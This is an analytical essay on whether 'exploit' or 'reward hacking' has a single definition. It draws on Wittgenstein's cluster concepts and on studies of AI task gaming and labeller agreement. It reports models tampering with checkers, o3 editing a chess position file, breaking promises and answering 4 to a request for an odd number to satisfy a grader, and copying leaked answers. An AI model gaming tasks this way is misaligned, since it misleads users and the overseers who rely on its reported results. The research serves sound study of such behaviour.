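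Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, and they describe the second model in each pair as the first with further reasoning training. This is closer to a before-and-after comparison. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 it rose by 56%, far less than the roughly 23-fold difference in Thaman's benchmark. The results don't conflict, because R1 and R1-Zero are different models and the tasks also differ, but neither figure is a general estimate of reinforcement learning's effect.

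On average, gaming rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. We would expect this difference if models had learned exploits in training, where much of the work is coding. But the models also became more capable, and some of the earlier ones made too little progress on the harder tasks to have any chance of gaming them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning it teaches.

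Other experiments produced task gaming without reinforcement learning:

- *Countdown-Code* describes a setting in which a model can solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks it. When researchers trained models on example solutions, contaminating as little as 1% of the examples with hacks was enough to teach hacking.
- Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack without demonstrating it. Depending on the documents, hacking went up or down. They describe the work as preliminary.

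These results show that task gaming can occur without a flawed reward, but not what causes it in the models people use, which have been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. The contaminated examples were also flawed training data, so a developer who found that problem would fix it much as they would fix a bad reward.

Producing hacking with reinforcement learning can also be hard. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Training on them elicited less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that their Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in separate experiments with example solutions.

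A better test would be to train two copies of a model with the same reinforcement learning, except for a loophole in one copy's grader, and then compare them on new tasks. *Steering RL Training* describes a suitable kind of loophole, which a model can discover without being prompted or previously trained to hack. If only the copy trained with the loophole gamed the new tasks, the flawed reward would be the cause. If both copies gamed them equally, the essay's speculation about persistence would be much more plausible.

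### Models that care what the grader rewards

The essay allows one exception to its distinction, the reward seeker, which is a model that works out how training assigns reward and pursues that reward for its own sake. Such a model would treat training itself as a task to game, and it might flatter people because it has worked out that flattery scores well. The essay says that nobody had yet observed one.

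*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a similar result in unreleased versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during training, before any safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

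A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The two copies of each version differed only in the documents they had read, so this is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the model did, and that their effect grew as training went on.

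It is weaker evidence that the two phenomena have merged. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, while the essay's exception covers only models that value approval for its own sake. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that a model can also hack without thinking about reward, for instance by habitually marking difficult tests to be skipped.

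One of their examples, however, is hard to assign to either phenomenon. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. This resembles task gaming because the model pursued a score it knew about at the user's expense. But it ignored the request rather than finding a loophole in it, and training had apparently strengthened this habit of putting the grader first.

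## The view that "exploit" is a cluster concept

When o3 answered a request for an odd number with 4, it was hard to say which of the two phenomena this was, but the answer had several faults. The user didn't get what they had asked for and would have rejected it, and the model apparently chose it to satisfy a grader. On the cluster view, an exploit is a high-scoring solution with enough faults like these, and no single fault has to appear in every exploit.

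People tend to adopt this view after seeing definitions fail. *Clusters without cluster concepts* (2022), a blog post that argues against the view, uses knowledge as an example. Philosophers define knowledge as justified true belief, find that this isn't sufficient, and look for a further condition to add. A popular alternative is to say that the conditions all matter but that none is necessary or sufficient. The same can happen with "exploit". Someone defines it as a high-scoring solution that nobody foresaw, finds that Move 37 fits the definition but isn't an exploit, and looks for a further condition.

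### Games, threads and blurred edges

The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reprints the central passages with a commentary. In section 65, an imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has talked about all sorts of "language-games" without saying what makes something a language. Wittgenstein admits this, because he thinks the things we call language have no one feature in common and are related to each other in many different ways.

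His example in section 66 is games. He tells the reader to "look and see" whether they have something in common, rather than assume that they must. Many board games and card games have winners and losers, but patience has no opponent, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it isn't winning or losing. Chess and tennis take very different kinds of skill. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing, but it lacks most of the other features.

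Section 67 compares these similarities to those between relatives, who may share a build, a walk or an eye colour without any one trait being common to them all. In Shawver's illustration, Jack has Al's eyebrows, Al has Bob's smile, and Bob has Elmer's ears, so Jack and Elmer are linked only through Al and Bob. Wittgenstein also compares a concept to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres rather than from one fibre running its whole length.

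A cluster concept has no fixed boundary, though anyone may draw one for a special purpose. Wittgenstein thinks people can use the word well without one, just as they could measure a distance in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. In sections 70 and 71, which Shawver reprints in *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, he answers the worry that a concept with blurred edges is not a concept at all. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and said that an area without clear boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein replies that it makes sense to point and tell someone, "Stand roughly there."

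He also thinks that giving examples is a proper way to explain a word. The learner is supposed to use the examples to apply the word to new cases. The teacher isn't using them to hint at a definition that the teacher can't put into words.

That fairly describes how people learn the term "reward hacking". After hearing about the boat and a few other examples, they can recognise the disabled check without having been given a definition. But "roughly there" is not precise enough when something depends on whether a person at the edge is standing in the right place. The edited test is a case at the edge, and more examples like the boat don't help us decide whether it counts.

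### Gaut's stricter version

Resemblance alone doesn't settle how much is enough. The philosopher Berys Gaut gave the idea a more exact form in an essay on the concept of art, published in 2000. Helliwell, in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*, traces this form to Wittgenstein's remarks on proper names, which John Searle developed in 1958. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, quote Gaut's account and reduce it to four conditions on a set of criteria:

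- If all the criteria hold, the concept applies.
- Some smaller sets of criteria are also sufficient, though it may be indeterminate exactly which.
- No criterion is necessary.
- At least one criterion must hold.

Gaut suggested ten criteria for art, including beauty, the expression of emotion, a high degree of skill and the intention to make a work of art. Ancient Egyptian art lacks several of these, since it shows little concern for individuality and wasn't made as "art". Gaut thinks it still qualifies because it is beautiful, skilful and complex, and belongs to an established form. If none of the ten criteria is necessary, an object can qualify by meeting all ten or any nine, so there are at least eleven ways to be art. With five criteria, there would be at least six ways to be an exploit.

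Aaron Meskin found that these conditions admit irrelevant criteria. If "made on a Thursday" is added to the ten criteria for art, all eleven together are still sufficient, the same smaller sets are still sufficient, and being made on a Thursday isn't necessary. Being made on a Thursday would therefore count towards being art, and by the same reasoning, being written in Python would count towards being an exploit.

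We can fix this by requiring that each criterion sometimes make a difference to whether the concept applies. Longworth and Scarantino call a set of criteria minimally sufficient if it is enough for the concept to apply but would not be enough if any criterion were removed. Each criterion must belong to at least one such set. The Python criterion belongs to none, because removing it from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set.

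They also drop the requirement that no criterion be necessary. Gaut had allowed an exception, since a work of art has to be the product of an action. They argue that a concept is unlike "square" when no list of conditions is both individually necessary and jointly sufficient for it, which can be true even if one or two conditions are necessary. The cluster view of exploits needs the same allowance, because a solution that scores badly isn't an exploit whatever else is wrong with it.

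### The six cases against five criteria

Three of the criteria below come from the proposals for a single test: the solution misses the true goal, the person who set the task would not endorse it on learning all the facts, and the agent crossed a boundary. The other two are that fixing the flaw in the set-up that made the gain in score possible would remove the gain, and that the solution relied on a flaw in the grader itself.

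| Case | True goal missed | Not endorsed | Boundary crossed | Gain vanishes when the flaw is fixed | Flaw in the grader relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move 37 | No | No | No | No | No |
| The disabled check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The copied labels | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The flattering answer | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
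| The edited test | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |

The grader in the telecom task correctly found that the copied labels matched the right answers. The flaw was that those answers were on a public website. The table's two yeses for the flattering answer depend on the assumption that a grader of answers has a flaw if it gives extra credit for unwarranted praise. A company that wanted to sell flattery would disagree. In the edited-test case, the code would have passed the original tests, so the agent would have lost nothing if the test file had been protected. The agent did make use of a grader that ran a file it could change, but it is hard to say whether it relied on this, since it didn't need to.

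An exploit clearly does not have to cross a boundary, since the boat crossed none, or rely on a flaw in the grader, since copying the labels did not. Missing the true goal is also unnecessary for anyone who thinks that copying the labels would be an exploit even if the telecom company only wanted its records sorted.

An exploit whose gain would remain after the flaw was fixed is harder to find. Suppose an agent both turns off a proof checker and overwrites the checker's verdict. Fixing either flaw alone would leave its score intact, but fixing both would not, so this case only shows that the criterion should refer to all the flaws together. A better counterexample is an agent that works out the customer records correctly, then downloads the labels and submits those to be safe. If the labels had been inaccessible, it would have submitted its own file and scored the same. Most people would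 probably still call the copied submission an exploit, though anyone who excuses the edited test may want to excuse this too.

Lack of endorsement is the hardest criterion to drop. An exploit is a solution people consider illegitimate, so it would be strange if the person who set the task endorsed it as a way of doing the task. The criterion may well be necessary, but it explains little unless one can say why that person rejects the solution.

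No criterion is sufficient by itself. An agent may open a forbidden file by accident and ignore it, and a sponsor may reject a valid proof out of spite. A more serious counterexample is a programmer whose code has an unnoticed bug. The code misses the true goal, the user would reject it if they knew about the bug, its score would fall under better tests, and it passed only because the tests had a gap. It crossed no boundary. Its row in the table would be identical to that of the boat, researchers' favourite example of an exploit, even though the bug is an honest mistake.

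So these five criteria can't be the whole cluster. The obvious addition is that the feature is there because it raises the score, which also distinguishes hardcoding from an accidental bug. This isn't sufficient either, because AlphaGo chose Move 37 to raise its chance of winning, but a cluster theorist needs a criterion like it.

### An argument about chess

People already reason this way without a theory. In an experiment by Palisade Research, language models with access to a command line had to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they were. Some of them, including o3, edited the file that stored the position. The researchers called this hacking, and a reader objected in an online forum.

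The reader listed the features of a typical case of hacking a chess game: getting into a system you weren't meant to enter, breaking through security measures, and gaining an advantage that everyone would regard as cheating. The reader then argued that none of these was clearly present in the experiment. The models had been given access to the files and told to look around, and there was no security to break. They had also been told simply to win, with nothing to suggest a tournament or a measurement of playing strength.

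This is almost exactly Gaut's fourth condition. The reader claimed only that something with none of the usual marks of a hack shouldn't be called one, not that every hack must break through security. In a later comment, the reader gave innocent reasons for changing the file. A programmer might want to check whether Stockfish resigns properly when it is far behind, and a player might want to practise finishing a game from a winning position.

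One of the researchers replied that chess normally has well-defined rules, which the models know, and that most of the models they tested had not edited the file. Another participant pointed out that o3 cheated even with prompts that gave it less encouragement. A third thought that if a student did the same on a puzzle where it was allowed, a teacher might well call it "the hacking solution".

They disagreed about two things. One was how to fill in the cells, such as whether the instructions permitted the edit. More facts can help with that, and the researcher suggested experiments with clearer prompts. The other was what belongs on the list. The case for calling this a hack is much better if breaking a game's familiar rules counts towards hacking even where nobody has said that they apply. The participant who described the teacher doubted that there was any "ground truth" about whether this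 was cheating beyond what participants, test-givers and onlookers generally think.

### Changing two weights

Some criteria may also matter more than others. Suppose the criteria have weights that add up to 10, and a solution is an exploit if it scores at least 7. A solution gets the full weight for each criterion it meets, half the weight if it is unclear whether it meets the criterion, and nothing if it doesn't.

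Someone who runs a benchmark might give 3 points for crossing a boundary, 1 for relying on a flaw in the grader, and 2 for each of the other criteria. The copied labels then get 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 8, and the flattering answer gets 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 5. Someone who designs rewards might swap the weights for the boundary and the flaw, because they have to repair the grader. The copied labels then get 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6, and the flattering answer gets 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 7.

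| Case | With 3 for the boundary and 1 for the grader's flaw | With 1 for the boundary and 3 for the grader's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The boat | 7 | 9 |
| Move 37 | 0 | 0 |
| The disabled check | 10 | 10 |
| The copied labels | 8 | 6 |
| The flattering answer | 5 | 7 |
| The edited test | 3 | 3 |

The boat, the disabled check and Move 37 get the same verdict either way. The copied labels and the flattering answer swap ranks, and each crosses the threshold, although no fact about them has changed.

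The second set of weights gives an awkward result, since the copied labels looked like a clear exploit from the start. Clear cases limit which weights are reasonable, but this one is only weak evidence that the weights are wrong. If the reward designer resolves the unclear cell by deciding that the copied file missed the true goal, the copied labels get 7 and count as an exploit again. The flattering answer can get anything from 5 to 9 under the same weights, depending on its two unclear cells. Counting an unclear cell as half a point is a convenient simplification, and here it decides both verdicts.

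The edited test gets a low total under both sets of weights, so it is not an exploit under this version of the cluster view. A user who cares a lot about who changes their files would disagree and raise the weight on boundaries. Gomez's rule, which counted any edit to the test files as hacking, in effect makes that one criterion sufficient.

### Whether resemblance needs a common origin

The most influential reply to Wittgenstein came from Mandelbaum (1965). *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts* gives the example of someone who shuffles a pack of cards, lays them out in piles and turns them over one by one to tell fortunes. You can't insist that this is a game, however much it resembles patience. Similarly, two boys fighting in anger may look very like two wrestlers in a gymnasium, but only the wrestlers are having a contest.

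According to Mandelbaum, Wittgenstein looked for the wrong sort of common feature. People who look alike have a family resemblance in the literal sense only if they are also related, and you can't see common ancestry in a face. Games, too, may have something in common that wouldn't appear in a rule book, such as the purpose for which people invented them. Mandelbaum suggests that the common feature might be their capacity to absorb players or spectators in something of no practical use. He argues only that one has to look in the right place before deciding that games have no such feature, not that they must have one.

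The point applies well to exploits, because some of them look just like honest work. The copied file could match an honest one line for line, and the buggy program and the boat have the same row in the table. In both pairs the difference is in the history, which is roughly where Mandelbaum would have looked for it.

A monist, who believes that a single test separates exploits from other solutions, could build a definition on this. An exploit would be a solution that exists because it raises the score in some way other than serving the goal the score stands for. The boat and the disabled check fit this definition, and so does the flattering answer if the goal of an answer is to inform. Move 37 doesn't fit, because winning was the goal. The accidental bug doesn't fit either.

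This definition is better than any of the three single tests, and it may be as good as a single test can get. But like them, it doesn't settle whose goal counts, as with the copied labels. For the edited test, it helps by requiring an investigator to find out why the agent made the edit. If the agent was correcting a mistake in the test, though, people who think it shouldn't have edited the file at all will still object, and the definition doesn't resolve their objection.

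Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, used common origin differently. He argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some underlying cause keeps them together. Members of an animal species, for example, share many traits, though any one member may lack a given trait. Interbreeding and common descent explain why the traits occur together, so the cluster is not arbitrary even though no single trait is essential.

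Exploits plausibly have such a cause. A score captures only part of what somebody wants, and a system searches hard for whatever raises the score. When the search finds a flaw, the solution will often miss the goal, the designer will usually reject it, and the gain will tend to vanish when somebody repairs the flaw. That would explain why the criteria are met together in the cases of the boat and the disabled check, and why people find one word useful for such different events.

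But the same search produced Move 37, so this cause can't be what makes something an exploit. It explains why the criteria cluster, but not how many of them a case must meet to count as an exploit. There may also be more than one cause. If a model can learn to game tasks from training data in which every final answer is honest, as one experiment suggests, then flawed rewards don't cause every case, and Boyd's account would support two overlapping clusters rather than one.

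### A definition of Wittgenstein's own example

The cluster view would look much weaker if games turned out to have a definition. Bernard Suits thought they had one, and in *What Is a Game?* (1967) he builds it up by trying simpler definitions and finding what they leave out.

Suits begins with the thought that players choose inefficient means. Runners in a race, for example, go round the track instead of cutting across the infield. Golfers don't seem to be inefficient, because the aim in golf is to get the ball into the hole with a club, and using a club is the only way to do that. Suits answers this objection by separating two aims. One is a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning winning, such as a ball being in a hole. The other is to win, which means bringing about that state of affairs by the means the rules permit. Golfers use inefficient means to the first aim, because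 the rules exclude more efficient ways of getting a ball into a hole.

That still isn't enough, because moral rules also exclude efficient means. A politician who refuses to lie to win an election is not therefore playing a game. Suits says the politician has some further reason for following the rule, whereas players accept the rules just so they can take part in the activity. *Games and the Good* quotes a short version from Suits's later book, *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

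Thomas Hurka found Suits's definition of a game so convincing that he accused Wittgenstein of being "lazy" for not looking harder. *On the Concept of a Game* (2011), which quotes the remark, argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* gives examples against both necessity and sufficiency. Ring-a-ring-a-roses doesn't seem to have an aim that can be described apart from the game. Two people throwing a ball back and forth never need to appeal to a rule, and any rules written down for them would only describe what they already do. A marathon, however, seems to meet all of Suits's conditions, although people don't normally call it a game.

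A supporter of Suits can say that his definition is meant to capture what is important about games and needn't follow every use of the word. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from Wittgenstein's and doesn't refute his claim about the ordinary word. According to the same critique, Wittgenstein objected to the assumption that every good definition must identify an essence, not to definitions as such.

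Even so, Suits makes it harder to argue that a concept has no definition just because nobody has found one. His definition of games covers chess, golf and poker very well, even though they seemed to have little in common. Longworth and Scarantino concede something similar about art. A long record of failed definitions is some evidence that no definition exists, but it falls well short of proof.

On Suits's account of cheating, a golfer who lies about their score may get the trophy but hasn't won, because winning requires following the rules. But in ordinary work, breaking a rule needn't spoil the result. Suits imagines someone running across a lawn, despite a sign forbidding it, to save a sleeping professor from a man-eating plant. The professor is just as safe as if the rescuer had kept to the path.

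A benchmark is like golf, and a user's coding request is more like the rescue. An agent that copies a benchmark's answers gets the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. An agent that edits a test while writing correct code may have broken a rule, but the user still gets a working program. This difference helps explain why copying the labels seems worse than editing the test, and why it mattered so much in the chess argument whether the models were really playing a game. It doesn't help explain the CoastRunners case, because the boat followed all of the game's rules.

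### A list that amounts to a definition

If certain sets of criteria are sufficient, one can write them all down, and the list is itself a necessary and sufficient condition. The benchmark weights show how this works. A solution reaches 7 points out of 10 only if the criteria it fails to meet are worth no more than 3. So it may fail on the boundary alone, or on the grader's flaw together with one of the criteria worth 2. Write $G$ for missing the true goal, $E$ for lacking endorsement, $B$ for crossing a boundary, $V$ for a gain that vanishes and $F$ for relying on a flaw in the grader. Then

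$$\text{Exploit} \leftrightarrow (G \wedge E \wedge B) \vee (G \wedge B \wedge V) \vee (E \wedge B \wedge V) \vee (G \wedge E \wedge V \wedge F),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". In words, an exploit either crosses a boundary and meets at least two of $G$, $E$ and $V$, or meets all four of the other criteria without crossing one. Each of the five criteria is missing from at least one of the sets, so none is necessary.

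Wittgenstein anticipated this argument. If someone proposed that all games share the property of having at least one feature on a list, he would reply that they were "only playing with words". He compared this to saying that the overlapping of a thread's fibres is something that runs through the whole thread.

Longworth and Scarantino take the opposite view and call the list a definition. They think art has a definition of this kind, provided that it can be indeterminate whether some of the sets are sufficient. They also rule out lists whose items already presuppose the concept being defined, such as "bachelor or husband or uncle" and so on as a definition of "male". Likewise, "test tampering or answer copying or sycophancy" lists kinds of exploits without explaining what makes them exploits.

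Their position seems right, and accepting it barely weakens the cluster view. The formula above is a definite test, and in that sense the monist is right. But hardly anyone who hoped for a single test had this in mind, because they wanted to learn what exploits have in common. The formula doesn't explain why these four sets belong together and others don't. Explaining that would require something like Boyd's common cause, or a purpose that the list serves.

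The flattering answer crosses no boundary, so under the formula it must meet all four remaining criteria to count as an exploit. Two of those cells are unclear, so its status is undecided until someone fills them in. The weighted total hid this uncertainty by giving the unclear cells half points, which led to a score of 5 and a verdict of "not an exploit".

### Whether anything resembles anything

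Any two things resemble each other in some way. Longworth and Scarantino repeat Noël Carroll's example of an alien's carburettor, which resembles Rodin's *Gates of Hell* at least in being a material object. If resembling the recognised masterpieces were enough to make something art, everything would be art. Mandelbaum had raised a similar worry in a footnote, asking what would stop a name from applying to more and more things if overlapping similarities were enough.

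This succeeds as an argument against defining exploits by their resemblance to the boat. Move 37 and the boat's behavior both came from reinforcement learning, surprised the people who had built the systems, went against the way people normally play, and scored well. If resemblance were enough, Move 37 would be an exploit.

Gaut's version avoids this problem because it names its criteria and requires enough of them to hold, though how well this works depends on the threshold. Fokt, writing about Gaut's account of art, points out that two things could fall under a cluster concept without sharing any relevant property, by meeting entirely different sets of criteria. That can't happen with a threshold of 7 out of 10, since any two sets worth at least 7 points share criteria worth at least 4. It could happen with a threshold of 5 under the benchmark weights, where one solution might qualify by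 crossing a boundary for a gain that a repair would remove, and another by meeting the remaining three criteria.

The difficulty then becomes choosing the criteria. Longworth and Scarantino raise this difficulty against theories that sort things by how closely they match a typical example. Nearly all artists have surnames that begin with a letter between A and Z, but nobody should use this to identify art. Typical exploits also have irrelevant features, probably including surprise. A cluster theorist can test a proposed criterion by looking for two solutions that differ only on that criterion, where one is an exploit and the other isn't. Surprise seems to fail this test, because the boat would have been just as useless to a designer who expected it to circle. Another criterion, the reason a feature is present, passes because it separates the boat from the bug.

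This method relies on people agreeing about the pairs. They disagree, for example, about an agent that openly corrects a faulty test and one that does so silently, so the method won't show whether disclosure belongs on the list.

### Drawing a boundary for a purpose

People can still choose a precise definition of "exploit" for a particular purpose, which is called explication. Rudolf Carnap, who gave the standard account of explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), used the example of "fish". People once used the word for more or less any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excluded whales, because they could state many more general truths about the remaining animals. The new concept was more useful, but it didn't show that earlier speakers had misunderstood their own word.

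Carnap asked that the new concept be exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. It should also be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, though he allowed considerable differences. By these standards, a counterexample to a definition of "exploit" is much less damaging. Gomez's rule counts agents as hackers even if they repaired a bad test and solved the problem. This is a serious fault if the rule is meant to capture what people mean by the word, but a much smaller one if it is an explication meant for comparing conditions. Zoologists similarly departed from ordinary usage when they defined fish to exclude whales, although Gomez's rule departs from it by including cases rather than excluding them.

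Researchers who use "reward hacked" in a narrower or wider sense than the everyday one have to tell readers so, which they often forget to do. Otherwise, readers who see that a model "reward hacked" in a certain share of runs will naturally assume the everyday sense, and the figure will mislead them even if every run was counted correctly.

Wittgenstein and Carnap nearly agree here. Wittgenstein accepted that we can draw a boundary for a special purpose, and denied only that the word was unusable before we did so. A monist can therefore still hold that there can be a single test for each sufficiently specific purpose, and that some of these tests are better than others. Some conditions, especially a high score, are probably necessary. Wittgenstein's argument also doesn't rule out that a definition based on why the solution is there may yet cover every clear case.

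The claim that the ordinary meaning of "exploit" already includes a test that decides the contested cases is much harder to defend. Suppose two people agree on every fact about the edited test, including what the instructions allowed and why the agent changed the file, but only one of them calls it an exploit. The monist has to say that one of them has misunderstood the word, but it is hard to see how the way they use it elsewhere would show which one.

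## Do the criteria agree when real runs are labelled?

If two people can agree on every fact about an edited test and still disagree about whether it is an exploit, it matters how often this happens. If one property underlies all exploits, then missing the true goal, lacking endorsement and crossing a boundary are all signs of it, and people who label runs by these different criteria should mostly pick out the same ones. If they often pick out different runs, a single underlying property looks much less likely.

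Finding that the criteria usually agree on ordinary cases would be less informative, because a cluster theorist who thinks the criteria share a common cause also expects them to occur together most of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often report the percentage of runs on which two labellers gave the same verdict. This percentage can be misleading when exploits are rare. Suppose two people label the same 100 runs. They agree that 5 are exploits and 85 are not, and each labels 5 more as exploits that the other does not. They agree on 90% of the runs, but only half of the 10 exploits each person found were also found by the other.

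Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement that chance would give, $p_e$. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 10% of runs would both say "yes" 1% of the time and both say "no" 81% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

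A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each person had said "yes" to half the runs, chance agreement would have been only 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

### Agreement on planted shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* gave seven language-model agents three kinds of prediction problem and told them to get the best score they could on a public test set. It then rescored each submission on a hidden test set, where the planted shortcut didn't work.

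- In the entity-overlap task, each record comes from a source such as a user or device, and each source has its own offset that nobody can predict from the other data. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a source's past values instead of predicting. The hidden test has new sources.
- In the near-duplicate task, every public test record has four almost identical copies in the training data, with exactly the same answer. The hidden test has no such copies.
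- In the no-signal task, a coin toss decides every answer, so no honest method can do better than 50% except by luck. An honest agent would report that it found no pattern.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled all 1,258 runs under the same written rule.

| Task | Runs Claude called hacking | Runs GPT called hacking | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 81.1% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 0.887 |
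| Near duplicates | 71.7% | 73.3% | 97.6% | 0.941 |
| No signal | 11.7% | 21.0% | 86.4% | 0.521 |
| All three | 54.8% | 59.4% | 93.6% | 0.872 |

A third model, GLM-5.2, later labelled the same runs and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of them and with Claude on 93.5%. This is good agreement, though it helped that the judges could see each submission's score on the hidden test.

Kappa was lower on the no-signal task than on the entity-overlap task because the judges disagreed about four times as often. The small number of runs counted as hacking on the no-signal task doesn't explain the gap. Kappa treats "yes" and "no" alike, and the entity-overlap verdicts were just as lopsided towards "yes", so chance agreement was similar on the two tasks, at about 72% for no-signal and 71% for entity-overlap. Lopsided verdicts do lower kappa for a given amount of disagreement. If the no-signal verdicts had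 been evenly balanced, 86.4% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.73.

The criteria also disagreed on the no-signal task. The agents' instructions forbade any use of the public test's answers except through the scoring program. Agents often read the answers anyway and used them to compare candidate models, which crossed a stated boundary. But under the labelling rule, this alone was not reward hacking if the submitted program didn't incorporate the leaked answers and did no better than chance on the hidden test. A judge was supposed to record it as a concern about the process and then judge the submission. In all 41 no-signal runs that both judges called hacking, the submitted code didn't plainly show an exploit, so the label depended on evidence from the record of the agent's work.

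The researchers attribute the disagreement to "different noise thresholds", and the counts are consistent with this. GPT-5.4 alone flagged 47 of the no-signal runs, while Claude alone flagged 8. In the smallest version of the task, the public test has 20 records, so someone guessing at random would get 13 or more right about 13% of the time. An agent that tries many models and keeps the best will often find one that does well by luck. Even people who all accepted the outcome test could disagree about how large a gap between the public and hidden scores is too large.

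Separated criteria may also have contributed, if GPT-5.4 gave some weight to the forbidden reading despite the rule. The agreement figures can't distinguish this from a stricter threshold. It would help to compare the split verdicts with the judges' records of whether a leak drove the agent's choice of solution.

Two model judges can also agree on a verdict that a person would reject. The researchers had people label 31 runs. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, excluding unclear verdicts. When the two judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases. The researchers chose mostly difficult runs, so these figures don't estimate the judges' accuracy on ordinary ones.

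### What labellers disagree about

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 attempts by a small model, Qwen3-8B, to solve programming contest problems. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts, and a simple rule labelled the rest. A person who hadn't seen the labels then checked 305 attempts, using a language model to help read the code. The person and the labels agreed on whether the agent had taken a shortcut for 97.0% of these attempts (kappa = 0.94).

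The two labellers agreed on the exact kind of shortcut only 78.5% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. For example, one labeller might say that a program hardcoded its outputs, and the other that it was a general program with a special branch for the visible test inputs. Disagreements like these don't affect whether the run counts as an exploit.

Of the nine disagreements about whether there was a shortcut at all, two were plain mistakes by GPT-5.4, which flagged programs that always printed the same output, although that output was correct for every input. Two more were about borderline special branches. In the other five, the agent had made the test file invalid or changed its expected outputs, and the person didn't count the edit as a shortcut. These five cases don't show how common such disputes are, because there are so few of them and Jiang and colleagues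 chose the sample to cover every category. Still, more than half of the nine were about editing tests, one of the contested cases that the single-test proposals handle badly.

Labellers agreed less when they had to work out where an agent's knowledge came from. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair real bugs in open-source projects. Since the human-written repair is already public, an agent may be able to download it or remember it from training. Three language models voted on whether each agent had tried to get an outside solution and whether this had helped. Two of the researchers labelled 400 runs by one agent, covering 100 tasks under four conditions. They agreed with the models in 87.8% of runs on whether the agent had tried to get an outside solution, and in 82.3% on whether this had helped.

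In half the runs, the agent was also told to work independently and not to use outside or remembered solutions. The published counts are enough to calculate kappa for each condition.

| Instructions | Internet | Agreement on attempts | Kappa | Agreement on successes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | On | 95% | 0.59 | 93% | 0.63 |
| Standard | Off | 87% | 0.45 | 70% | 0.24 |
| Work independently | On | 86% | 0.65 | 77% | 0.37 |
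| Work independently | Off | 83% | 0.22 | 89% | 0.30 |
| All four | | 87.8% | 0.75 | 82.3% | 0.62 |

Kappa for attempts is higher when the four conditions are pooled than within any one of them. Nearly every agent tried to find a solution in some conditions, while few did in others. Agreement about that difference raises the pooled kappa, even if labellers often disagree about particular runs within a condition.

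The models and the person agreed least about successes when the agent had standard instructions and no internet. Of those 100 runs, the models labelled 18 as successes that the person didn't, and the person labelled 12 that the models didn't. With the internet off, almost the only way to succeed was to remember the published repair. Under the labelling rule, writing code from memory of the repair counted as a success, but only thinking about what the repair might be did not. Labellers therefore had to decide from the agent's written reasoning whether it was remembering or working something out, and whether the memory had helped, which is hard even for people who accept the rule.

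Others might reasonably reject the rule. A programmer who remembers how a project fixed a bug normally gets credit for experience, and the standard instructions didn't forbid agents from using what they remembered. As with the copied labels, the rule suits Ludwig and colleagues, who wanted to measure independent problem-solving, better than it suits someone who just wanted the bug fixed.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) covers a much wider range of behaviour. A language model wrote realistic coding conversations that showed either honest work or one of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers reviewed them. The engineers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 on whether a conversation contained a hack and 0.82 on its kind. The engineers rejected about a fifth of the conversations, and did so more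 often for subjective kinds of hack such as complexity gaming, which includes writing deliberately inefficient code. The final set of 517 conversations leaves out the rejected ones, so it probably contains fewer doubtful cases than the original.

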